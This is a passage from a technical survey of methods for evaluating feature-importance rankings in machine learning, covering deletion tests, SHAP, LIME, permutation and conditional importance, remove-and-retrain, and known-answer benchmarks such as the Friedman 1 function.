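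An absolute value cannot be expanded into pairs like this. The signed change would be simpler still, but rises and falls would cancel. Suppose two trees both split on $x_1$, one at 0 and the other at 1, and each adds 1 to the prediction when $x_1$ is above its threshold. A row with $x_1 = 0.5$ gets a prediction of 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to $x_1$ lowers the prediction to 0 with probability 0.31 and raises it to 2 with the same probability. The signed change averages 0, while the squared change averages 0.62.

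The running time grows with the square of the number of nodes. Forty trees with 31 nodes each have 1,240 nodes, which makes about 1.5 million pairs of nodes to process for every row and every set of features. When the researchers gave random sampling about the same computing time in their 2024 preprint of the same title, its estimates differed from the exact values by between 3% and 30% on average.

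They also used the measure to build a ranking. Their *greedy* procedure starts with the feature that has the largest squared gap on its own, then adds the feature that gives the largest gap together with the first, and so on. With 11 features, this takes at most 66 calculations per row, even though there are 40 million possible orders. Only the first choice is certain to be the best for its position, for the same reason that single removals guarantee only the first step of a deletion test.

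Gajewski and colleagues compared the greedy ranking with SHAP on 1,599 red wines, whose quality a model predicts from 11 chemical measurements, and on 20,640 records of Californian house prices with eight features. They trained single trees and ensembles of up to 40 trees with XGBoost, a widely used library that adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. For the ensembles, the greedy ranking got a better PGI squared than SHAP even when the noise in the test differed in size from the noise in the ranking. For single trees, it won only when the test used enough noise. A ranking built to maximise a measure should do well on that measure, so the researchers also compared how concentrated the rankings were. They counted how often each feature came first across rows and computed the entropy of the counts, which is 0 if the same feature always comes first and about 3.5 if all 11 wine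 features do so equally often. The results for the ensembles were:

| Data | SHAP | Greedy, noise 0.1 | Greedy, noise 0.3 | Greedy, noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 2.64 | 3.06 | 2.79 | 1.73 |
| Housing | 1.75 | 2.32 | 1.98 | 0.53 |

SHAP is more concentrated than the greedy ranking at the two lower noise levels and less concentrated at the highest. Concentration is a doubtful goal, because a method that ranked the same wrong feature first in every row would get a perfect score of 0. The preprint suggests that the greedy method may find globally important features better than SHAP in some respects. The abstract of the published version calls the two methods comparable, which fits these numbers better. Both rankings in this experiment are local, and the global figures are averages over rows.

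### One order for a whole table

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) tests global rankings that give one order of features for all rows. The data cover 5,964 shipments of medicines and other health supplies, and the models predict whether each shipment goes by air rather than by truck or ship. Four of the 47 features are numbers, such as weight and quantity, and the other 43 are yes/no columns for the destination country and product group. Balfaqih and Arief trained six kinds of model, from logistic regression to tree ensembles, 100 times each on different splits of the data. For the first 20 runs, they ranked each model's features by mean absolute SHAP over 100 test shipments. They also ranked the features with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the predictions for altered versions of that row.

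They then replaced the top five features and measured the average change in the predicted probability of air transport, in percentage points:

| Order | Replaced by column means | Replaced by values from other rows |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| LIME | 16.3 | 17.9 |
| Random | 4.7 | 5.9 |

With column means as replacements, the SHAP order also reversed 22.5% of the predicted classes, against 5.2% for random orders. With values from other rows as replacements, the SHAP order beat all 20 random orders in each of the 120 combinations of model and training run. One such result has a p-value of $1/21$, or about 0.048. The 120 results are not independent, since they reuse the same shipments, but chance is a poor explanation for their consistency.

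However, a random order is a weak baseline here, because most of the 47 features barely matter to any of the models. Five features drawn at random include, on average, only about 0.5 features from the true top five. The gap between SHAP and LIME is much smaller, at one to two points.

Feature-importance rankings differed across the six kinds of model. Balfaqih and Arief argue that this reflects real differences between the models, because SHAP and LIME both passed the deletion test. That doesn't follow, because the test compared the rankings with random orders, and many different rankings for the same model could pass it. A direct check would be to replace features in the logistic regression in the order computed for the random forest, and see whether that order does worse than the regression's own.

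The test also treats each country as a separate feature. Replacing each value in the Zambia column with the column's mean gives every shipment a small fraction of a Zambian destination, and drawing a value from another row can give a shipment two destinations. The researchers acknowledge both problems. Treating all the country columns as one feature, as Hameed and colleagues do with categories, would have avoided them.

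Two other recent papers propose new global rankings and test them by deletion. In *MCIR* (2026), perturbing the top-ranked features lowered a model's accuracy on the HAR data. In *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026), removing features in the new method's order did the most damage. Each method's designers also chose its test, so these results need to be repeated independently. *MCIR* states that low agreement with KernelSHAP or SAGE does not show that either ranking is better, since the methods measure different things.

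### A language model that reads table rows

Some researchers now fine-tune language models to make predictions from tables, with each row written out as text. An analyst can delete a field such as "age:50" and run the model on the remaining text, without needing a replacement value. *TABSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) applies this approach to an eight-billion-parameter model on Adult and on a heart-disease table with 1,025 patients and 13 features. The method runs the model on up to 800 subsets of a row's fields and compares the resulting class probabilities with those for the full row. A feature's score, a simplified relative of the Shapley value, is the average similarity for subsets that contain the feature minus the average for subsets that don't.

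In the deletion test, the researchers removed up to ten fields from each row and recorded the probability of the class the model originally predicted. They compared removing fields in TabSHAP's order with removing them in a random order and in the SHAP order for an XGBoost model trained on the same task. They report that TabSHAP's order made the probability fall sharply and was significantly more faithful than the other two. But they show the curves only as graphs, without the areas under them, error bars or a significance test.

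The comparison with XGBoost is less informative than it looks because the XGBoost ranking explains a different model. Across the Adult dataset, the two global rankings had a rank correlation of about 0.65. The language model gave more weight to occupation and education, while XGBoost relied more on numeric features such as weekly working hours. A ranking that describes XGBoost well should therefore do worse on the language model. Comparing TabSHAP with a second explanation of the language model would have been a stricter test. TabSHAP also removes fields in the same way as the test, so its scores already measure the effect of that removal.

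TabSHAP's similarity measure has no direction, so a field that counts against the predicted class can get a high score. Deleting that field raises the probability of the class, which worsens TabSHAP's result on the deletion test. TabSHAP therefore didn't get its result by optimising exactly what the test measures. The test deletes fields in a separate order for each row, so it is evidence about TabSHAP's local attributions. The global ranking on Adult has no deletion test of its own.

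### A lead that disappears

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, show how much an explanation method can benefit from a test that resembles it. They applied three local methods, LIME, KernelSHAP and *feature ablation*, to logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on 32 public tables. Feature ablation, the tabular counterpart of occlusion, replaces one feature at a time with its mean. Two of their five measures concern faithfulness. One perturbs features and correlates the changes in the prediction with the importance scores. The other, *selectivity*, is a deletion test that removes features cumulatively.

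The researchers grouped the models into ten bands by how well they classified. The table gives the range of the band averages for rows that all three models classified correctly:

| Method | Correlation (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

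Feature ablation has by far the highest correlation, which the researchers attribute to the logic it shares with the measure. It has no such lead on selectivity, where the three methods differ by at most about 0.04 within any one band. Someone who saw only the correlations would have concluded that feature ablation is far more faithful than SHAP.

Using too few samples may also have made KernelSHAP's scores less accurate. The researchers used 200 samples per row. The tables had 93 features on average, but one had 1,776, and a regression cannot determine that many unknowns from 200 samples. Slight changes to a row also altered KernelSHAP's scores far more than LIME's, which is consistent with sampling noise. LIME was the most stable of the three methods but had the lowest correlations, so stable scores do not necessarily reflect the model's behaviour.

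Two of the remaining measures concern this steadiness, and the last records how evenly an explanation spreads its scores. Rows that all the models misclassified gave broadly similar results, which is reasonable because an explanation can describe the reasons for a wrong prediction as faithfully as those for a right one. All five measures apply to single rows, and the study used at most five rows per class in each group, so the study does not test global rankings.

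### Steering the features inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested global rankings of features that exist only inside a language model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Steering* means raising or lowering one of these features while the model runs and observing how the output changes.

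The researchers used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They recorded the features' values at the last word of sentences from film reviews to make a table with one row per sentence. They then trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on this table as classifiers, or *probes*, to predict whether a sentence is positive, and ranked the features with SHAP and other methods. For the main test, they kept the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the logistic regression and were active in at least 5% of sentences. They steered each feature and measured how much this changed the probability GPT-2 gave to "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

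The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and the steering effects. Asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

| Probe | Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Logistic regression | The probe's weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
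| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |

Features with larger SHAP scores tended to have larger effects, but the relationship was weak and depended on the set-up. Steering each feature at every word instead of only the last reduced the correlation for the neural network to 0.21, which was no longer significant, while the correlation for the logistic regression stayed at 0.24. In ten random draws of 20 features, no individual correlation was significant after the correction, though 20 features are too few to detect an effect of this size reliably.

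The absence of a correlation for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged *signed* SHAP values. For the logistic regression, a feature's global score is then its weight times the difference between two means:

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \bar{b}_j)$$

Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's mean over the 2,000 sentences explained and $\bar{b}_j$ is its mean over 100 reference sentences. Both sets come from random splits of the same reviews, so the two means differ only by chance. For example, if a feature has a weight of 2 and a mean of 0.50 in the explained sentences, its score is −0.10 when its reference mean is 0.55 and +0.10 when its reference mean is 0.45. The sign of the score is therefore close to random, although a higher value of the feature always moves the probe's prediction towards a positive review. The signs of the probe's plain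 weights don't depend on these chance differences, and they did predict the direction of the effects. The size of $\Phi_j$ is more informative than its sign, since features with large weights and variable values tend to have larger chance differences. Mean absolute SHAP would have been a better ranking for testing the size of the effects, but it can't be used to test their direction because it has no sign.

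The experiment also involves two models, since SHAP explains the probes while steering measures effects on GPT-2. The researchers chose this deliberately to test whether the ranking holds for the language model. But the probes classified only about three quarters of the sentences correctly, and they may rely on features that GPT-2 uses differently. SHAP's ranking could therefore be perfectly accurate for a probe and still correlate poorly with the steering results. Steering the same features and recording the probe's output would show whether a low correlation comes from SHAP's description of the probe or from differences between the probe and GPT-2.

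Some of the other results are more favourable to global scores. In 100 individual sentences, the researchers set active features to zero one at a time. For the neural network, the global SHAP scores predicted the sizes of the effects better (correlation 0.37) than the sentence's own SHAP values did (0.08). The difference was not significant for the logistic regression. The researchers also edited sentences so that the source of the sentiment change was known. When they added a clause with a sentiment word, SHAP identified the features whose activity had changed with a score of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. When they deleted a sentiment word, the score was 0.52. They suspect that a deletion shifts many features, each by too little to detect.

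### Which findings recur

Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness measure into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to score each comparison, and how to combine the scores. The experiments differ on all three, so their conclusions can be compared but not their numbers.

| Experiment | Order tested | Change to the input | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
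| Hameed and colleagues | Global and separate | Median, another row's value or most distant value | Model performance |
| Gajewski and colleagues | Separate | Added noise | Squared change in prediction |
| Balfaqih and Arief | Global | Mean or another row's value | Change in probability and class |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Separate | Field deleted from the text | Probability of the predicted class |
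| Pereira and colleagues | Separate | Fixed baseline value | Change in prediction |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | Global and separate | Internal feature raised or set to zero | Preference between two words |

Informative rankings beat random orders in all three experiments that compared them (the freight experiment, the TabSHAP experiment and the one by Hameed and colleagues). This is the best-supported finding, but beating a random order is also the least demanding test of a ranking. Methods do best on tests that use the same operation as they do, as feature ablation and the greedy ranking did. When a test uses a different operation, the differences between established methods shrink or change sign.

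How the methods compare depends on the settings. With more noise, SHAP and the greedy ranking swapped places on concentration, and feature ablation lost its lead under a different faithfulness measure. The choice of reference values mattered a lot for separate orders but little for global ones. Only Hameed and colleagues recorded performance against the true labels, and no experiment in the table reports both performance and prediction changes for the same global ranking. A reader therefore can't tell from these experiments whether a feature such as $x_3$ in the three-feature model, which moves the predictions without improving them, ranks high or low for the right reason.

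Replacing values with a typical one and drawing them from other rows gave nearly the same results, both in the freight study and in Hameed and colleagues' guardrail areas, so the choice between these two methods may matter little. But both ignore the links between columns and can therefore fail in the same cases. None of the experiments in the table used conditional replacement, which takes those links into account.

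## Retraining and realistic replacement

When replacing a feature's values in a fixed model raises the error, the model may have needed the feature, or the replacement may have created off-distribution inputs, where the model's predictions are unreliable. The second possibility is a serious concern when columns are correlated. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

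### Why shuffling overrates correlated columns

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou measured the problem on simulated tables with ten features and a formula they had chosen:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

Every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ had a standard deviation of 0.1. In one version all the features were independent, and in the other $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9. The researchers generated 2,000 rows, trained a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks.

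With independent features, all three models ranked the features in the order of their coefficients. With correlated features, the forest and the neural network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The linear model still ranked the features correctly because the true relationship is also linear, so the model extrapolates correctly into regions without data.

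In a variant where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had coefficients of 0.8, more data removed the error at low correlations but not at high ones. At high correlations, the pair's average rank, counting from the least important feature, never fell below 5, although the coefficients imply a rank of 4.

A simpler simulation, in which only one of two correlated columns affects the outcome, shows how shuffling can make the irrelevant column appear important in a forest. Suppose income depends on work experience and not on age. Because the two rise together, some trees split on age to separate low earners from high earners. Shuffling the ages can produce a 19-year-old with thirty years of experience. Trees that split on age now predict a low income for this person, while trees that split on experience still predict a high one, so the forest's prediction changes and age appears important. Neural networks' predictions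 instead varied widely from one network to the next in regions without data, so shuffling could cause large changes in either direction.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou say they want to learn about the relationship behind the data, not to audit a fixed model. A high permutation score for age accurately reflects how much the forest relies on age, but it is misleading about how age relates to income.

### Training again after removal

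One remedy is to let the model adapt to the missing features. Sara Hooker and colleagues (2018) proposed *ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked share with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking is good, the new network should be much less accurate.

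The ROAR experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, show how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a fixed model's accuracy. The original network classified 76.68% of intact images correctly. After the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, while networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the fixed network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance, since the remaining pixels still held enough information to classify most of them. Under ROAR, several popular attribution methods ranked pixels no better than a random order did.

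Retraining also introduces problems. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels give the new network an extra clue. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores connected with blurriness. Neither problem should affect a global ranking of table columns. The analyst deletes the same columns from every row, so the deletions contain no information about any particular row. Columns also have no spatial arrangement, so blurriness does not apply to them.

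To apply ROAR to a table, an analyst deletes the top-ranked column and refits the model, then deletes the top two and refits, and so on down the ranking. LOCO deletes one column at a time and restores it before deleting the next. For a ranking of 12 columns, ROAR requires 11 refitted versions of the model. Comparing that ranking with 20 random orders, with five training runs per version, takes up to 1,155 runs.

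Sara Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on an artificial table with 16 columns, only four of which carried information about the class. They removed the columns in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The refitted linear model lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone, but the fixed model's accuracy fell quickly. The researchers treat the fixed model's result as a false alarm. However, all 16 columns also contained shared random noise, and a least-squares model gives weight to the uninformative columns because they help it subtract this noise from the informative ones. The fixed model therefore depended on the uninformative columns, even though a refitted model could do without them.

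### Two identical columns

Permutation importance and retraining importance differ most when one column copies another. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the same standard normal column, let the model be $x_1 + x_2$, and let the target equal the model's output, so that the error is 0. Shuffling $x_1$ creates an error of $x_1 - x_1'$, where $x_1'$ is the shuffled value. The average square of this error is 2, and the same is true for $x_2$, so each column has a permutation importance of 2. If $x_1$ is deleted and the model is retrained, the new model is $2x_2$, which still has no error. Deleting $x_2$ instead gives the same result, so each column has a retraining importance of 0.

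The same calculation works when the columns are only partly correlated:

| Correlation | Permutation, each column | Retraining, each column | Conditional replacement, each column | Retraining without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Conditional replacement gives exactly twice the retraining score because it uses a random plausible value, which is a worse guess than the average plausible value that the retrained model in effect uses. The factor of 2 does not change the ranking of the features. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou prove more generally that, under squared error and with the best possible predictor as the model, the two methods estimate the same quantity up to a constant factor.

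The identical columns also illustrate Fisher and colleagues' objection that retraining tests a different model. The models $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ make the same predictions on every real row, but the permutation scores for the two columns are 8 and 0 for the first model and 2 and 2 for the second. Retraining gives 0 and 0 for both models, so it cannot reveal which column a deployed model uses. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses ROAR to evaluate image explanations, acknowledges that the test mainly indicates the dataset's key features.

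Sara Hooker and colleagues raise the objection themselves and reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This is reasonable when the new model comes from the same training procedure. But if accuracy does not fall, either the original model did not use the inputs or other inputs contain the same information, and the identical columns show how different those two cases are. Retraining is easier to defend as a test of the data, since it shows whether the outcome can be predicted as well without a given column.

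Retraining a model without a feature shows how well a new model can perform without it, which is what a bank needs to know when deciding whether to stop paying for a credit-bureau score. Retraining can't tell a regulator whether the bank's current model uses sex, because a score of 0 for sex might only mean that occupation and working hours can stand in for it. A hospital worried about a faulty sensor also needs to test the model it already has. For a biologist looking for genes to study, retraining with one gene removed at a time is a poor guide, since every gene in a closely correlated family could score near 0.

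### Drawing plausible values

Conditional replacement keeps the model in use and tries to make the altered rows realistic. It requires a *sampler*, a procedure that draws plausible values for a column given the rest of the row. There are four common approaches:

- **Grouping** shuffles a column only among similar rows, as Strobl and colleagues do with the cutpoints of a tree. Within a broad group, the columns may still be correlated.
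- **Residual shuffling** predicts the column from the others and exchanges the prediction errors between rows. If a person's predicted age is 45 and the borrowed error is −6, the new age is 39.
- **Knockoffs** are artificial copies of the columns, constructed without using the outcome. Swapping any column with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
- **Generative models** learn the distribution of whole rows. Liu and Zheng (2018), for instance, produce knockoffs with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and reconstructs it.

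Residual shuffling can still produce impossible values, such as an age below zero. To prevent this, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) converts each column to a normal distribution by rank, shuffles the residuals on that scale, and converts the results back. This keeps every value within the column's range. The paper proves that the new rows have the right distribution if the converted columns are jointly normal. It also applies the conversion to knockoffs.

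For permutation-style scores, a sampler has to model one conditional distribution per column, and its errors distort the scores. Suppose a sampler for the identical columns replaces $x_1$ with $x_2$ plus an error of standard deviation $s$. The score of $x_1$ is then $s^2$, so $s = 0.5$ gives a score of 0.25 when the correct score is 0. Overfitting lowers scores instead. A sampler that has memorised the table returns each row's original value, so every feature scores 0.

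Borgonovo and colleagues give a striking example from the Boston Housing data, which describe 506 areas by 13 features. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features and explained 92% of the variance on test data. These are the permutation-style scores for two features:

| Sampler | Share of land zoned for large lots | Crime rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | about 220 | about 95 |
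| Residual shuffling after conversion | about 0.72 | about 0.65 |
| Knockoffs after conversion | 54 | (not reported) |

The variance of house prices is 84.3, so giving every house another house's prediction would produce a squared error of only about 170. Shuffling the zoning column alone produced a larger error, so the model must have predicted absurd prices. SHAP had the same problem. One house had a market value of 8.8 thousand dollars and a prediction of 6.0, but a SHAP value of 448 for its tax rate, because some of the artificial rows had predictions as low as −1,000.

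Realistic replacement matters here, but the two realistic samplers give the zoning column scores that differ by a factor of 75, so the correct score is unknown. The choice of sampler affected the random forest much less, probably because a forest averages outcomes from its training rows and so cannot predict a price outside their range.

The samplers did better on Giles Hooker's simulated table, which Borgonovo and colleagues rebuilt. The correct conditional score of $x_1$ and $x_2$ falls from 0.167 when the columns are independent to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. Both samplers came close to the correct values for the linear model and the neural network, but their scores varied more for the forest. Ordinary shuffling inflated the pair's scores for the forest but left them near 0.167 for the neural network. The original study found inflation for both models, so the size of the problem seems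 to depend on how the network is trained.

The two studies also use different standards. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou judged the shuffled rankings by the coefficients, which put $x_1$ level with $x_3$. The conditional scores put $x_1$ below $x_7$, even though the coefficient of $x_7$ is half as large. A ranking that matched the conditional order perfectly would therefore look wrong if judged by the coefficients.

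Categorical features add a further difficulty. *xplainfi* (2026) presents software for computing importance scores and compares its results with those of another package, fippy, on bike-rental data. The two packages gave different conditional scores for the year and for whether a day was a working day, probably because they implement their normal-distribution samplers slightly differently and such samplers are a poor fit for categories coded as whole numbers.

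### Choosing which columns to hold fixed

König and colleagues proposed *relative feature importance*, which lets the analyst choose which relationships the replacement preserves. The method draws the new value of feature $j$ from its distribution given a chosen set of variables $G$, and the value is otherwise independent of the row and the outcome. The score is ordinary permutation importance if $G$ is empty and conditional importance if $G$ contains all the other features.

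The set $G$ can also include variables that are not inputs to the model. Suppose a lender's model uses a score based on postcode, $P = 0.8R + 0.6E$, where $R$ is a protected attribute outside the model and $E$ is everything else about the area. Let $R$ and $E$ be independent and standard normal, and let the model's output and the target both equal $P$. The permutation importance of $P$ is 2. If the replacement keeps $R$ fixed and changes only $E$, the importance is $2 \times 0.36 = 0.72$. The other 64% of the importance of $P$ is shared with the protected attribute.

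König and colleagues prove that if adding variables to $G$ changes a feature's score, the feature must be statistically related to those variables, given those already in $G$. Such a change would support an auditor's suspicion that postcode acts as a proxy, but it would not show that the lender intended it to. The method still needs a sampler, though the sampler is usually easier to build when $G$ is small.

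### Testing correlated columns together

Columns that can replace one another can also be removed as a group. In the example with identical columns, retraining without both raises the error by 4, but retraining without just one of them leaves it unchanged. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou consider joint removal followed by retraining the most reliable way they know to detect when columns compensate for one another, and they point out that no combination of single-column scores can reveal the joint effect.

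*iLOCO* (2025) turns the comparison into a score by adding the two single retraining scores and subtracting the joint one, which gives $0 + 0 - 4 = -4$ for the identical pair. A strongly negative score indicates two important columns that can replace each other, and a positive score indicates an interaction. Checking every pair requires training many models, since a table with 50 columns has 1,225 pairs.

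Testing features in a hierarchy of groups, as Lee and colleagues did with diagnosis codes, reduces the number of tests. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at each level to limit the expected share of discoveries that are false. The procedure identifies the finest level at which the data support a claim of importance, which may be a family of diagnoses rather than a single code. Groups can come from an existing classification or from clustering, as in their study of viral genes, where neighbouring regions of the genome form a group.

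The procedure assumes that a group containing an important feature is itself important. That fails for the model $x_1 - x_2$ when the two columns are identical. Shuffling either column alone changes the predictions, but shuffling the pair together leaves every prediction at 0, so the columns would never be tested individually. An auditor worried about mistyped values would then miss that an error in one column can change the prediction. Shuffling a group together also keeps rows realistic only if the group has little correlation with the remaining columns.

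### How the remedies compare

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou compared ordinary shuffling in a random forest with shuffling a column and then retraining, using hourly bike-rental data with 14 features. Many features ranked similarly under both methods, but temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling and low after retraining, probably because season and month supply much of the same information as temperature. An analyst selecting features by ordinary shuffling might have kept temperature rather than year.

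Shuffling before retraining can still make irrelevant features look useful. In another simulation, the same researchers added irrelevant columns, each correlated at 0.7 with one of the ten original features, and tested whether the additions significantly improved a forest. A sound test should give false positives about 5% of the time. Shuffling the added columns and retraining gave a much higher rate in many settings, especially when there were many added columns. Drawing replacements from the true conditional distribution, or using knockoffs, brought the rate back to about 5%. Shuffling had removed the columns' correlation with the useful features, and that correlation can help a forest even when the columns add no new information. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou therefore regard drawing conditional replacements and then retraining as the best approach, although it has the drawbacks of both remedies.

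*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) compares retraining with a conditional method called Sobol-CPI, using gradient-boosted models. In a simulation with correlated features, both methods separated important from unimportant features about equally well. But retraining took much longer and gave irrelevant features nonzero scores, possibly because two separately trained models differ for reasons unrelated to the removed feature. Sobol-CPI is the paper's own method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

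*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) objects that these remedies score correlated features too low. In its simulations with a correlation of 0.8, most versions of LOCO gave those features much lower scores than the paper considers correct. Low scores would still be right for someone deciding which column to delete.

Retraining also depends on how well the refitted model learns. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves that errors in the models fitted without a feature carry over into LOCO and SAGE scores. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests how much the choice of model matters, using simulated data with known conditional importances. It compares boosted trees with two *tabular foundation models*, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables. When the outcome depended only on interactions between features, the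 LOCO scores had these average errors and scores for recovering the true order:

| Model | Average error in LOCO scores | Recovery of the true order |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular foundation models | 0.027 to 0.028 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Boosted trees | 0.044 to 0.058 | 0.65 to 0.71 |

The foundation models had lower errors for every type of outcome, though they were only modestly better at recovering the order when the true relationship was linear or a simple threshold. They were sometimes worse at identifying which features matter at all. With 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, TabPFN-3 scored about 0.67 on that task and TabICLv2 about 0.57, compared with 0.75 for the average boosted-tree model.

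## Tests where the right answer is known

Researchers can make up for the lack of a known correct ranking by building *known-answer tests*. In one kind, they write a formula for the outcome, generate a table of data from it, train a model on the table and compare the ranking with the formula. In the other, they rank the features of a transparent model, such as a linear regression, and compare the ranking with the model's coefficients.

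A ranking can pass one kind of test and fail the other. In the three-feature example, the outcome is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the model is $2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5x_3$:

| Method | Order | Against the outcome's weights (2, 1, 0) | Against the model's weights (2, 1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | correct | wrong |
| Mean absolute SHAP | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | wrong | correct |

The SHAP ranking doesn't match the outcome's formula because the model has learned something false about $x_3$, and the SHAP scores describe the model accurately. Comparing a ranking with that formula therefore tests the training and the explanation together, and a poor result doesn't show which one failed. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) discusses this problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. With a transparent model, the right answer comes from the same function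 that the method explains, so a mismatch must come from the explanation or from a disagreement about what importance means.

### Whether the model learned the formula

Agarwal and colleagues give an example with four columns, A to D. The label depends only on A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model can therefore rely on C and D and still be very accurate. A test that treats A and B as the right answer would then mark a correct explanation of that model as wrong.

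A model can learn to use different features from the ones a test's designers intended, and the OpenXAI benchmark tries to prevent this by generating its own data. The generator produces well-separated clusters of rows, with independent features inside each cluster, and randomly chooses which features affect the label in each one. The researchers prove that any accurate model trained on such data will rely on the chosen features.

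Later work disputes how far this guarantee extends. *XAI-Units* (2025) objects that it doesn't cover the imperfect models that ordinary training produces. Akhavan Rahnama plots a neural network trained on four such clusters. In one cluster, the nearest decision boundary separates the rows by a feature that has no importance in the answer key. This is expected because a feature with no effect inside a cluster can still help identify which cluster a row belongs to.

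A test can avoid depending on how well a model was trained in two ways. *XAI-Units* pairs each synthetic dataset with a handcrafted model that fits it perfectly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep a trained network and measure a feature's importance in a row by lowering that feature's value by 0.01 and recording how much the network's output changes. Their three features take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, so the altered row is still on the grid of allowed values and isn't off-distribution.

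Earlier tabular benchmarks have been criticised for supplying only a global answer, which can't be used to check explanations of single rows. This limitation doesn't matter when testing a global ranking.

### The Friedman 1 function

A formula does not provide an answer key until someone chooses a definition of importance. One of the most common test formulas, which the statistician Jerome Friedman published in 1991, shows why:

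$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2) + 20(x_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5$$

The inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Three appear in separate terms, so each contributes the variance of its own term. A uniform input has a variance of $1/12$, so $x_4$ contributes $100/12 \approx 8.33$ and $x_5$ contributes $25/12 \approx 2.08$. For $x_3$, the squared distance from 0.5 has a mean of $1/12$ and a mean square of $1/80$. Its variance is therefore $1/80 - 1/144 = 1/180$, and multiplying by $20^2$ gives a contribution of about 2.22.

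The other two inputs work partly in combination. Each contributes about 4.70 by itself, and another 1.79 depends on having both. Removing $x_1$ loses its own 4.70 and the whole 1.79, or 6.49 in total, while the Shapley formula splits the 1.79 equally and gives each input 5.59. A third definition of importance is the average steepness of the function along each input, ignoring the sign:

| Feature | Rise in the lowest achievable error without it | SAGE for the best model | Average steepness |
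|---|---|---|---|
| $x_4$ | 8.33 | 8.33 | 10 |
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 6.49 | 5.59 | 10 |
| $x_3$ | 2.22 | 2.22 | 10 |
| $x_5$ | 2.08 | 2.08 | 5 |

By steepness, four features tie for first place. By either of the other definitions, $x_4$ is almost four times as important as $x_3$.

The scores of $x_3$ and $x_5$ differ by only 0.14, so swapping them is a minor error, but it may greatly lower a measure based on ranks. With just $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, swapping the scores of $x_3$ and $x_5$ lowers the rank correlation with the correct order from 1 to 0.5. Swapping those of $x_3$ and $x_4$, which are 6.11 apart, also lowers it to 0.5. Cosine similarity, which compares the relative sizes of the scores, is 0.9998 after the first swap and 0.53 after the second.

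Akhavan Rahnama recommends rank correlation for tabular data because users usually see features in sorted order, but warns that the choice of similarity measure can change which explanation scores best. The paper's worked example doesn't show this, because rank correlation, cosine similarity and distance all favour the same explanation. The Friedman function is a better example of how the choice of measure can matter.

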